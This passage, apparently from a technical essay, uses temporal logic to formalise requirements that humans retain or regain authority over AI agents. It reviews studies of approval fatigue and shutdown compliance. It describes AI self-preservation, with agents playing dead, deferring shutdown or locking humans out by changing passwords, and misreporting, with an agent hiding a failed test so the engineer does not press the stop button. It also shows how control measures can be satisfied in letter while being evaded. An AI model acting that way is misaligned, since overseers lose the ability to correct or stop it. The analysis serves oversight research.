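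Perez also found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, people often lacked the legal authority or technical capacity to carry it out, so many of these cases look more like failures of (a) than like working stops that no one used.

Better evidence about unused interventions comes from people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation and conclude that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. One cause is approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Another is loss of practice, since operators who rarely step in lose track of the situation and eventually lose the skills to take over. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a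 reliable guide to what it will do.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired overseers approve.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize while its plan is still unfolding. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but point out that tired people also read explanations badly. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take, and that training on human preferences depends on the same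 overseers' judgement.

Some of the review's evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from self-reports, and the training effect is a hypothesis. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a controlled experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could inspect, test and change the code before submitting it. They fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

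More experience with AI agents did not help, although better Python skills did. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These last numbers are small, and most participants were intermediate programmers in a laboratory, so the exact rates may not apply to professional teams. But participants could intervene throughout, and most of the time they did not fix the defect.

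Asking for approval more often may not improve oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. This result doesn't come from an experiment with people, but if it holds in practice, a company could apply (c) to more and more actions, comply perfectly, and end up with worse oversight.

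A rule can also require people to use the stop. If w means "an intervention is warranted" and i means "a human intervenes", the rule is G(w → F≤k i). This is also a safety property, but an observer can refute it only by knowing when an intervention was warranted, which the participants in the experiment often missed. Dissanayake and colleagues knew because they had planted the defects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same at work, by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer doesn't catch a planted error by the deadline, the rule is refuted. The failure then lies with the overseer and the working conditions, and the AI may have satisfied (a) to (e) throughout.

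## Requirements that humans eventually regain authority

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run a warehouse on the condition that "control eventually returns to the operator". This condition could mean four things. In the formulas below, h still means "humans hold decision authority over the system now", but r now means "someone asks for authority back".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F h | Humans regain authority at least once |
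| G(r → F h) | Humans regain authority after every request |
| G F h | However late it gets, humans will hold authority again |
| F G h | Humans eventually regain authority for good |

The runs in the next table start in D (delegated), because a run that starts in S (supervised) satisfies F h in its first state, before humans have lost authority.

| Run | F h | G(r → F h) | G F h | F G h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
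| D D D …, no requests | no | yes | no | no |
| D S D D D …, one request, in the first state | yes | yes | no | no |
| D S D D D …, a request in every D | yes | no | no | no |
| D S D S D S … | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D S S S … | yes | yes | yes | yes |

F G h implies G F h, which implies the other two. The strongest formula isn't always the right one. A team that forever delegates work to an agent every night and takes over every morning satisfies G F h but violates F G h. F G h suits a project that is supposed to end. Switching the AI off permanently satisfies all four formulas, because h is true in O (off).

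No prefix refutes any of the four requirements, because continuing any prefix with S S S … gives a run that satisfies them all. Alpern and Schneider use the term "uniform liveness" for properties that the same continuation satisfies after every prefix. Two liveness properties can contradict each other, but these four cannot, because they share that continuation. The continuation is allowed even after L, because the classification ignores what a particular system can do.

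A drafter might prefer the rule "after every loss of authority, humans regain it", or G(¬h → F h). This is equivalent to G F h, which requires that at every moment, humans hold authority then or later. G F h implies the drafter's rule because it covers every moment, including those when humans lack authority. Conversely, if the drafter's rule holds, then at any moment humans either hold authority or will regain it, so F h is true at every moment. A run in which humans never lose authority satisfies both formulas.

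A finite record can confirm F h, because one state with human authority satisfies it whatever happens afterwards. No finite record can confirm the other three, because any record could be followed by a request and then D D D …, which would violate them all. Ten years of prompt returns to human authority therefore cannot confirm that humans will regain it after the next request.

### Ever longer absences

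G F h is a weak requirement. Suppose the AI's first period in charge lasts 2 steps, the second 4, the third 8 and so on, and humans get authority back for a single step after each. The nth absence lasts 2ⁿ steps, so after N absences and returns the run has lasted

(2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ) + N = 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 + N steps.

After 10 absences, the run has lasted 2,056 steps, and humans have held authority for 10 of them, about 0.5%. After 20 absences, they have held it for 20 steps out of 2,097,170, and the share tends to zero as the run continues. If a step lasts a minute, the 20th absence lasts about two years and the 30th about 2,000. The run still satisfies G F h, because humans regain authority after every loss.

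A requirement that humans hold authority for at least, say, half of the time in the long term would exclude this run. But this requirement is also a liveness property, because after any prefix humans could hold authority forever, which would make their long-term share 100%.

### Shutdown as reaching a safe state

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a definition of safe behaviour that resembles F G h. It models an agent as a policy in a Markov decision process. In each state the policy chooses an action, which determines a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. Some states are "safe", meaning that the agent is completely under human control and can never leave them. For example, it may have switched itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run. Reaching a safe state once is therefore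 enough for F G h.

An environment counts as safe with bound N if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Developers test agents in one environment and deploy them in another, so Gunter and colleagues ask whether a safe environment stays safe in this sense after a small change. They measure the change with a "bisimulation" distance, which treats two states as close if they bring similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close.

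The theorem assumes that the new environment is close enough to the old one and that none of the new environment's unsafe states is too close to a safe one. Every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average.

Without the second condition the theorem is false, because an agent could "play dead". In the counterexample, every move that used to switch the agent off instead leads to a state that closely resembles being off. There, the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ and has probability δ of returning it to an active state. This barely changes the environment, but nearly optimal policies now never reach a safe state. If δ is 0.001, the agent stays still for 1,000 steps on average, and someone who watches it for 500 steps has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing suspicious. Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms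 that played dead in evolution experiments.

The bound N is an average, which is much weaker than a deadline. Gunter and colleagues point out that any environment becomes "safe" in their sense if every step carries a 1/N chance of shutdown. With N = 1,000, such an agent has a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 steps and a 5% chance after 3,000. They don't consider this an adequate solution to AI safety. They also acknowledge that an agent can meet their definition while resisting shutdown for a time, then shut down "possibly too late". One remedy is to build a time limit into the safe states, for example by counting only states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment.

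A second result covers language models, where the policy is fixed and safety is the probability of ever reaching a safe state. A small change in the environment can lower this probability only at a limited rate, but the limit grows roughly with the square of the time the agent typically takes to reach a safe state. The guarantee is about 10,000 times looser for an agent that takes 1,000 steps instead of 10, so the result guarantees little for agents that return control slowly.

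No later paper seems to have extended these theorems, and later theory has dealt instead with resistance to a particular shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever it expects strictly more reward from continuing. Such an agent might still shut down later, once it expects less reward from continuing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. If that means nobody ever asks for authority back, the run satisfies G(r → F h), even if humans never regain authority.

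### From "eventually" to "within k steps"

Replacing "eventually" with "within k steps" turns all four requirements into safety properties. For example, F≤k G h requires humans to hold authority at every moment from step k onwards, so a single lapse at or after step k violates it. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) describes the same shift for real-time requirements.

Real orders to stop can come with such a deadline. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. By contrast, the EU AI Act's stop-button clause requires a procedure that halts the system "in a safe state" but sets no time limit.

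Current shutdown tests also use deadlines. On two of the three datasets that Biyani and colleagues used, a model had one response to stop, plus one more if it first checked that the request was genuine. It could also answer DEFER, which postponed the shutdown and counted as non-compliance. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request but deferred because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Kimi missed the test's deadline, but it might have stopped a minute later, which would satisfy G(r → F o), where o means "the AI is off".

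Across seven models, responses were non-compliant 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on the two benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks, and 1.4% of the time on recorded sessions with real developers. In those sessions, 70.5% of the non-compliant responses were explicit postponements or refusals, while most of those on the benchmarks were commands that continued the task. These rates measure how often models missed a short deadline, not how often a model would never have stopped. Biyani and colleagues note that answering TERMINATE does not establish a lasting shutdown, so this answer does not by itself satisfy F G o.

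### "Some bound exists"

A drafter who doesn't know the right k might write "there is some limit on how long humans go without authority". This excludes the run with doubling absences, because those absences eventually exceed any limit. It is still a liveness property, because after any prefix humans could hold authority forever, which would keep every absence within some limit. For example, an absence of 100 steps rules out a limit of 99 but not a limit of 1,000.

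Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, study this kind of requirement for schedulers, which decide which of several tasks a processor works on next. An ordinary fair scheduler never neglects a task forever, but may neglect it for longer and longer. For example, if the tasks are l and r, the schedule l r l l r l l l r … is fair, even though r waits longer each time. They propose to require that each schedule also have some limit on how long a task can be neglected, without specifying that limit. They argue that this loses nothing in practice, because any real scheduler that makes no random choices has finitely many states, so a fair one must have a limit.

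Similarly, if a finite model of an AI system has n states and satisfies G F h, humans regain authority within n steps of every loss. A longer period without human authority would include two visits to the same state. The system could then repeat the loop between those visits forever, so humans would never regain authority, which contradicts G F h. A finite model that allows arbitrarily long periods without human authority therefore also allows a permanent loss. The five-state model allows both, because D can lead back to D. However, a realistic model may have so many states that a limit of n steps is of no practical use.

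This argument doesn't work for F G h. A counterexample is a model in which S leads to S or D, D leads only to O, and O leads only to O. Humans either supervise forever or delegate for exactly one step and then switch the system off, so every run satisfies F G h. But the delegation can come arbitrarily late, so no single k is large enough for all runs.

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, use a model like this to show that a system can satisfy "eventually" without having one limit that holds for all its runs. They find this troubling because designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some unknown number of steps". They add an operator, "prompt eventually", which a system satisfies only if the same limit of k steps holds for all its runs. Checking each run separately isn't enough, because each run has some limit of its own. For a finite model, checking formulas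 with this operator is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary temporal formulas.

### What a deadline costs

Setting a deadline means choosing a number k, and Kupferman and colleagues list reasons why designers avoid doing so. The right k may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, it may change whenever the system does, and a very large k can make the formal description too large to handle.

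For human control, the choice of deadline k also affects safety. If k is too small, an agent in the middle of moving a database may have to stop with half of the records in each place. If k is too large, the agent can do more damage before it is in breach. An agent given an hour can also take all of it, even if it could hand back control in a second. Once the agent has missed the deadline, the requirement gives no further reason to return authority, as with any broken safety rule. A series of deadlines with a further penalty for each additional hour would help.

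Another option is to use an event as the deadline. *VIGIL*, the system for checking agents against written rules, covers rules that require an agent to meet some obligation before it releases a piece of work. A control rule of this form might be "the agent releases nothing until humans have regained authority", or (¬release) W h. This rule is a safety property and needs no k. However, an agent that never releases anything can comply without ever returning authority.

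A fixed horizon ends the run itself at some step T. Every requirement then becomes refutable, because the record at step T is the whole run. *VIGIL* evaluates recorded runs in this way. However, some requirements change their meaning. No step follows T, so G F h and F G h both require only that humans hold authority at T. Under a one-year contract, an agent could keep authority for 364 days, return it on the last day and satisfy both. And if someone asks for authority back at step T while the agent still holds it, the run violates G(r → F h), although the agent had no time to respond.

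### What a proof of recovery has to assume

The five-state model does not have the property G F h. One reason is that a run can stay in D forever because nobody gives the command to return to S. A proof of recovery therefore needs assumptions about what people and equipment will keep doing. Suppose the operator of the warehouse agent sends requests over an unreliable connection, and assume the following:

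1. While humans lack authority, they keep asking for it.
2. If people keep sending requests, the connection eventually delivers one.
3. Whenever a request arrives, the system returns authority.

If humans lost authority and never regained it, they would keep sending requests forever, one would arrive, and the system would return authority, which contradicts the assumption. So humans regain authority after every loss, which is written G F h. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, made chains of reasoning like this a practical proof method. Each link states that if one condition holds, another must hold then or later.

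Assumptions 1 and 2 are "fairness" assumptions, which rule out runs in which something keeps being possible but never happens. Lamport distinguishes weak fairness, under which a step must eventually happen if it stays possible without interruption, from strong fairness, under which it must eventually happen if it keeps becoming possible, even with interruptions. If the connection keeps dropping out, requests can get through only intermittently, and weak fairness would allow every one of them to fail. The proof therefore needs strong fairness.

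van Glabbeek and Höfner (2019), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, describe a proof of this kind as a conditional guarantee: if the system does not behave fairly, "all bets are off". They consider the assumption indispensable for some purposes. A protocol that resends lost messages, for example, cannot be proved correct if the channel might fail forever. But they think that fairness is unwarranted by default. In their example, Bob keeps calling Alice, who could pick up the phone but always does something else. A fairness assumption implies that she eventually answers, although she may simply not want to talk to him.

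An AI in state C (consent-dependent) is in Alice's position. In the variant of the five-state model without L (locked out), it could always agree to return authority. If we assume strong fairness for every transition, it eventually does, but this proof of recovery assumes that the AI will cooperate. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in a finite model, strong fairness for every transition guarantees that a run reaches a set of states exactly when the set remains reachable from every state the system can get into. The proof of recovery therefore establishes only that a way back always exists. With L in the model, even strong fairness for every transition doesn't guarantee recovery, because there is no way back from L.

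They also show that, in a finite model, it makes no difference if one assumes instead that every possible transition has some fixed positive probability. This assumption may be reasonable for a bad connection, which eventually works for a moment. It is much less reasonable for an AI that has a reason to refuse, because the same reason may apply every time.

A weaker assumption, "justness", rules out only delays that have no cause. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's example, Alice and Bob's endless phone calls in London cannot stop Cateline from eating a croissant in Paris. Likewise, if a stop needs only a person and a switch that the AI cannot affect, the AI cannot delay it forever. The person still has to decide to use the switch, and assumption 1 may be the least secure of the three. Overseers may tire and stop asking, or an AI may persuade them that they don't need to.

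Even when all three assumptions hold, humans may wait longer each time to regain authority. If the connection takes twice as long to deliver each successive request, the result is the run with doubling absences.

### Is an unrefutable requirement any use?

A requirement that humans eventually regain authority would be met even if they regained it in 10,000 years, which would not help anyone alive today. Lamport considers the same objection for programs, that knowing a program will eventually stop is of little use if it might run for a billion years.

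The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put the objection in terms of contracts in *Position paper on "fairness"* (1987). He called an obligation "void" if nobody could detect a failure to meet it, such as a promise to think of someone three times a week. His technical example was a program that must print any finite number of zeros and then a one. A supplier could knowingly break the contract by delivering a program that prints zeros forever, and no customer could ever prove the breach by running it. Dijkstra concluded that void obligations do not belong in contracts and that fairness "can be ignored with impunity".

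Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless, since no finite observation can refute it either. Lamport also wrote a parody, *EWD 1013*, which was essentially Dijkstra's paper with "fairness" replaced by "termination", but he showed it only to a couple of friends because he feared it would give offence. He later wrote that the real argument for fairness, which the published reply had left out, is that it helps people reason about concurrent systems.

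The reply works against the claim that such requirements are meaningless, but less well against Dijkstra's point about contracts, because a customer who can only watch a program run cannot prove a breach of "it eventually terminates" either. A customer who can also read the code may be able to prove a breach, as with Dijkstra's faulty program, whose code shows that it never prints a one. Whether an obligation is void therefore depends on what evidence the parties can get. A promise that humans eventually regain authority has more force if the supplier must also provide a model of the system and a proof, although this is difficult when the system's behaviour depends on a large neural network.

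Dijkstra also pointed out that claims about probability are different. Nobody can prove that a roulette wheel is biased, but enough spins can show that it very likely is. The same applies to the average stopping times of Gunter and colleagues. If an agent stops after at most 100 steps on average, the chance that a run lasts 10,000 steps or more is at most one in 100. The chance that three independent runs all last that long is at most one in a million, so three such runs would be strong evidence against the claimed average, although they would not refute it.

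Lamport defends liveness as a compromise between checking safety alone and working out exactly how long everything takes. Understanding why something eventually happens can help people judge whether it happens soon enough. In the warehouse, the proof shows that the waiting time depends on three things engineers can measure: how often people ask, how often the connection fails and how quickly the system responds.

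A failed liveness check is even more useful. As Lamport notes, an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either. Likewise, if a model allows a run in which humans never regain authority, it violates the deadline version for every k, so there is no need to test individual deadlines. Checking whether humans eventually regain authority is therefore a good first test of a design. In a contract whose customer will see only logs, Dijkstra's objection still applies, and the clause should state a numerical deadline.

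## Whether humans could still regain authority

"Humans can always regain authority" can also mean that, whatever has happened so far, a return to human authority is still possible, even if it never takes place. This is a possibility property. It allows an engineer to leave a coding agent in charge forever, as long as there is always a way back. In branching-time logic, which describes all the futures open to a system at a given moment, the requirement is

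AG EF h.

Here A means "on every run from this point" and E means "on at least one run from this point". So from every state the system can reach, at least one run must lead to a state in which humans hold authority.

The five-state model lacks this property because it can enter L (locked out), from which it can never reach a state where h is true. The variant without L has the property because h is already true in S (supervised) and O (off), and both D (delegated) and C (consent-dependent) can lead back to S.

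The run S D D D … occurs in both models. In each, S remains reachable throughout the run, since D can always lead to S. The full model lacks the property because of other runs, and nobody can learn about those by watching S D D D …, even forever.

### Why no set of runs expresses it

AG EF h is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, because it is not a trace property. If it were, there would be a set of runs P such that a system has the property exactly when all its runs are in P. The variant without L has the property, so all its runs, including S D D D …, must be in P. A system that moves from S to D and stays there has S D D D … as its only run, so it would have the property too. But it does not have the property, because it has no way back from D.

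*"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980) used an argument like this to prove that linear-time temporal logic cannot express possibility. This logic describes one run at a time, with operators such as G and F. If a linear-time formula is true of all of a system's runs, it stays true when some runs are removed. A possibility property, such as that humans could still regain authority, may become false, because the removed runs may have contained the only way to regain it.

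The paper's title refers to two views of time. On the linear view, only one future will happen, so whatever is not "never" true must be true at some time. Lamport's note on *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* gives the example that if it doesn't always rain, it eventually stops raining. On the branching view, which considers all possible futures, "not never" requires something to come true in at least one of them, and "sometime" requires it in all of them. A promise that humans will "never be permanently without authority" is ambiguous in the same way. On the linear view it means G F h, and on the branching view it can mean AG EF h.

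Lamport also proved that the branching-time logic he considered cannot express F G h, so neither logic could replace the other. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, defined CTL*, a language in which "on every run" or "on some run" can precede any linear-time formula. Someone drafting control requirements can therefore use both F G h and AG EF h.

Lamport's argument matters for software updates because an update that only removes behaviours preserves every safety and liveness property of the system but can lose a possibility property. Suppose the AI in the variant without L sometimes agrees to return authority from C, and its developers retrain it to always refuse. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, yet C is now a lockout. A proof that the old version satisfies AG EF h therefore does not show that the new version does.

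### Possible for a particular system

In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport defines what it means for something to be "always possibly" true of a system. Let M be the set of runs that the system can produce. Then h is always possibly true if, for every prefix α of a run in M,

∃β: αβ ∈ M, and h is true at some point in β.

This resembles the definition of liveness, except that the system must be able to produce the continuation. In the full model, no run continues from S D C L to S, so h is not always possibly true.

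No single linear-time formula expresses possibility for all systems, but Lamport shows how to write one for any particular system. The formula has to describe the system's steps, because those steps determine what is still possible.

The definition also has a close link to closure. In the five-state model, any sequence of permitted moves from S is a run. For models like this, AG EF h holds exactly when

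M ⊆ cl(M ∩ G F h).

In words, every prefix the system can produce has a continuation, also possible in the system, in which humans regain authority again and again. If such continuations exist, a return is always possible. Conversely, if a return is always possible, we can extend any prefix to a state with human authority, take another step, extend to such a state again, and so on forever. The result contains only permitted moves, so it is a run of the system.

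G F h is then live relative to M, a property called "relative liveness" in the title of Nitsche and Wolper's *Relative Liveness and Behavior Abstraction* (1997). The pair of M and G F h is also called machine closed, meaning that nothing the system can do in finite time makes G F h impossible to satisfy.

S D C L is a bad prefix for G F h relative to the full model, though not in the ordinary sense. *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2016) studies such prefixes, along with prefixes after which a system will almost certainly violate a requirement. In its example, a system must eventually stop allocating memory, but an error makes it allocate memory after every request. The system could still comply if requests stopped forever, but the probability of that is zero. Similarly, if an AI takes over whenever a new task arrives, humans could keep authority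 for good only if tasks stopped arriving. A possibility property counts that future as possible, however unlikely it is.

Lamport uses the link to closure to prove possibility properties. In his example, x and y start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may instead raise or lower y by 1. To show that y can always reach 17, Lamport uses a plan that brings x to 0 and then moves y towards 17. He adds the assumption that the system eventually takes only steps from this plan and keeps taking them until y is 17. This assumption rules out no prefix, because the system can start following the plan at any time. Since y reaches 17 under the assumption, it must always have been possible for y to reach 17.

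Such assumptions can be too generous in a proof that humans will regain authority. Strong fairness, for example, is too generous for an AI in C. The same assumptions are suitable for proving that humans could regain authority, because that proof needs only one favourable continuation.

### Two systems with the same records

Suppose an auditor can see only whether h is true at each step. The auditor is investigating two systems, A and B, which both start in state 1.

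| State | h | Next states in A | Next states in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | false | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | false | (A has no such state) | 3 |

State 3 could represent a night when a coding agent replaced the passwords needed to revoke its permissions. System A satisfies AG EF h and system B does not.

Yet the two systems can produce the same set of records. By moving between states 1 and 2, each can produce every infinite sequence of "true" and "false" that starts with "true". State 3 adds only records that end in "false" forever, which A can also produce by staying in state 2. Even an auditor with every possible infinite record of both systems could not tell which one has a hidden lockout.

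After the record "true, false", B may be in state 2, where humans can still regain authority, or in state 3, where they cannot. Applying the definition of "always possibly" to the records would give the wrong answer, because the prefix "true, false" has a continuation in which h becomes true again. That continuation belongs to a run that went to state 2.

Lamport avoids this problem by requiring that what a system can do next depend only on its current state, not on how it got there. The value of h alone is not a state in this sense. If the auditor could see the state numbers, the two sets of runs would differ, and the auditor would see that in B only 3 ever follows 3. For the coding agent, a log should therefore record who can change the passwords as well as who is making the decisions.

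### Requirements on a whole set of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of requirements that depend on more than one run. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. For example, "the average response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty. A slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so checking each run separately isn't enough. If states contain enough information, AG EF h is also a hyperproperty.

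Clarkson and Schneider extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties. They imagine an observer who can restart the system at any time and so collects a finite set of prefixes of its runs. If a system violates a safety hyperproperty, some finite set of these prefixes is enough to show the violation, whatever other runs the system has. For a liveness hyperproperty, any finite set of prefixes could have come from a system that complies. They prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

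AG EF h is a liveness hyperproperty, so no finite set of observed prefixes can refute it. Those prefixes could always have come from a system in which any state can follow any other, and such a system can always return to a state where h holds. Even if an observer watched a thousand copies of an AI system stay in L for a thousand hours each, an exit might exist that none of them had taken. To rule out such an exit, the observer needs to know how the system works.

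Removing runs from a system cannot make it violate a safety hyperproperty, because any evidence of a violation in the remaining runs was already present in the original system. But removing runs can make the system violate AG EF h, as in the example of the retrained AI.

### Did the AI influence the stop button?

Because an AI can satisfy G(r → F h) by preventing anyone from asking for authority back, a drafter might add a rule that the AI must not influence whether people press the stop button. No single run can show a violation of this rule. Suppose a coding agent breaks a test and leaves the failure out of its report, and the engineer does not press the button. To find out whether the omission influenced the engineer, we need to know what the engineer would have done after an honest report.

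Noninterference, one of Clarkson and Schneider's main examples, has the same structure. This confidentiality rule requires that the commands of users with access to secrets not affect what other users see. For the stop button, the AI's actions correspond to the commands, and the button presses to what the other users see.

A strict version requires that in any two runs with the same outside events, people press the button at the same steps. Two prefixes are enough to refute it. For example, the agent might report the failed test in one, leading the engineer to press the button, and hide the failure in the other, where the engineer does not press it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking such a requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. Here the property would be that the button presses in both copies have matched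 as long as the outside events have. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses this technique to check hyperproperties with existing TLA tools.

People are not this predictable, though. An engineer might press the button on Monday but not on Tuesday for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI, and the strict version would count this as influence. A weaker version requires only that every run have a counterpart in which the AI sends no messages and people press the button at the same steps. This is a liveness hyperproperty, because a counterpart missing from the observed runs could always exist among the unobserved ones. The weaker version is too permissive. If the AI's persuasion cut the chance of a press from 90% to 1%, pressing and not pressing would both still be possible with and without the persuasion, so the AI would comply.

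Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. The rule could require that people be equally likely to press the button whatever the AI does, which resembles what Clarkson and Schneider call probabilistic noninterference. But this rule would also forbid an AI from reporting its own mistakes, since a report may well lead someone to press the button. A more sensible rule would compare only cases in which the AI gives people the same accurate and relevant information. Someone would then have to decide which information is relevant, because the theory of hyperproperties doesn't specify this.

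### Safety and liveness for trees

A tree can also represent what a system could do. The root is the first state, each state branches into its possible next states, and every run is a path through the tree. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) extends safety and liveness to requirements on such trees. It uses two kinds of partial tree in place of prefixes of runs. A finite-depth tree cuts off every path within some fixed number of steps. A "non-total" tree cuts off at least one path but may contain others in full.

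| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Universally safe | Every violating tree has a finite-depth beginning that no continuation can repair |
| Universally live | Every finite-depth beginning has a continuation that satisfies the property |
| Existentially safe | Every violating tree has a non-total beginning that no continuation can repair |
| Existentially live | Every non-total beginning has a continuation that satisfies the property |

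By these definitions, "humans hold authority at every moment of every run" is universally safe. AG EF h is universally live, because we can extend every path of any finite-depth tree with S S S …, and then every state in the tree can lead to one where humans hold authority.

AG EF h is not existentially live. Suppose the first state has two branches, one that we have cut off and another that continues D D D … forever with no side branches. We can add new states only at the cut, so the states on the other branch can never lead to h. To refute AG EF h, we therefore have to show everything that can ever follow from some state. A complete list of what an AI system could do in the next thousand steps is not enough, because some path might reach h at step 1,001. A finite model can be enough, since it can show that L leads only to L.

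Manolios and Trefler prove that every requirement on trees is the intersection of a safe requirement and a live one. Both parts can be universal, both can be existential, or the safe part can be existential and the live part universal. Some requirements, however, cannot be split into a universal safe part and an existential live part. One is "humans eventually hold authority on every run", and their argument shows that AG EF h is another.

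Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) point out that even a universally safe requirement can be impossible to monitor. For example, a rule might require an AI's next action to be the same whether or not its operator is watching. A tree with two branches, each one step long, can show a violation. But in any real run the operator is either watching or not, so a monitor cannot follow both branches.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner therefore define "reactive safety", for which one path is always enough to show a violation. Their example is a coffee machine with two rules. After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure immediately or eventually brew coffee. After someone presses the emergency button, it must never brew again. Together, these rules are not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because a machine that has kept a customer waiting for an hour could still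 brew.

However, the customer could press the emergency button at any moment, and the machine would then be unable to comply. A machine that makes the customer wait has therefore already failed, because it cannot guarantee that it will comply later. Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that it must answer every request with an immediate failure signal. Their formulas would also allow it to brew in the next step, but in either case the requirement to respond "eventually" has become a requirement to respond immediately.

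The same can happen with control rules. Suppose an agent must eventually return some passwords after a request, but must never touch them after a lockdown order. If people can order a lockdown at any time, the agent can be sure of obeying both rules only if it returns the passwords at once. Together, the rules leave the agent no time to finish its work, even if the drafter meant to allow it.

Reactive safety does not cover AG EF h. Ehlers and Finkbeiner show that reactive safety properties are exactly those that can be checked by testing every path against an ordinary safety property. Testing paths separately cannot establish that humans could still regain authority.

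### When the way back needs the AI's consent

In the variant without L, AG EF h holds even though humans in C depend entirely on the AI. A game that Lamport describes, from a definition of fairness Völzer and Varacca published in 2012, shows why. Two players take turns extending a run by a finite number of permitted steps, and the second player wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies a given requirement. If the requirement is G F h, the second player can always win exactly when AG EF h holds, because she can then steer the run to a state with human authority on each of her turns. But on her turns she also chooses the AI's steps, so she can get from C to S by making the AI agree, which real overseers cannot do.

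*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic that distinguishes between the players. The formula ⟨⟨X⟩⟩F h means that the players in group X have a strategy that leads to h whatever everyone else does. If X contains all the players, the formula is equivalent to EF h.

One example from Alur and colleagues is a protocol by which several processors share memory. An earlier specification required that it always be possible for each processor to read and write. They call this "collaborative possibility", because it may depend on the other processors' cooperation. They propose "adversarial possibility" instead, which guarantees each processor access no matter what the others do.

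Applied to human control, the stronger requirement is

AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩F h.

This is forced recovery: from every reachable state, humans can bring authority back by their own moves, whatever the AI does. To check it, we have to specify who controls each move. Suppose humans alone decide what happens in S, and the AI alone decides what happens in C. In D, both sides choose at the same time, with these results:

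| | The AI keeps working | The AI takes over the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans recall the AI | S | S |
| Humans wait | D | C |

Humans can force a return to S from D by recalling the AI, but they cannot do so from C, because there the AI can refuse forever. Removing only L therefore does not ensure that humans can force a recovery, but removing both L and C does.

| Model | A return is always possible | Humans can always force a return |
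|---|---|---|
| Full model | no | no |
| Without L | yes | no |
| Without C and L | yes | yes |

Even the last model allows the run S D D D …, in which humans never recall the AI, because forced recovery guarantees only that they could end the delegation.

Whether D allows forced recovery depends on the top right cell of its table, which gives the outcome when both sides act at once. If the AI's takeover won in that case, an AI that always tried to take over would end up in C, however quickly humans recalled it. An engineer who relies on a revoke command therefore needs to know what happens if the agent changes the passwords while the command is on its way.

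The formula begins with AG, so it covers every reachable state, including those that people reach through carelessness. A weaker requirement is that humans have a way to always stay in states from which they can force a return. The full model satisfies this weaker requirement because humans can choose never to delegate anything. A supplier could therefore meet it by telling customers not to delegate, even though delegation is the product's main feature.

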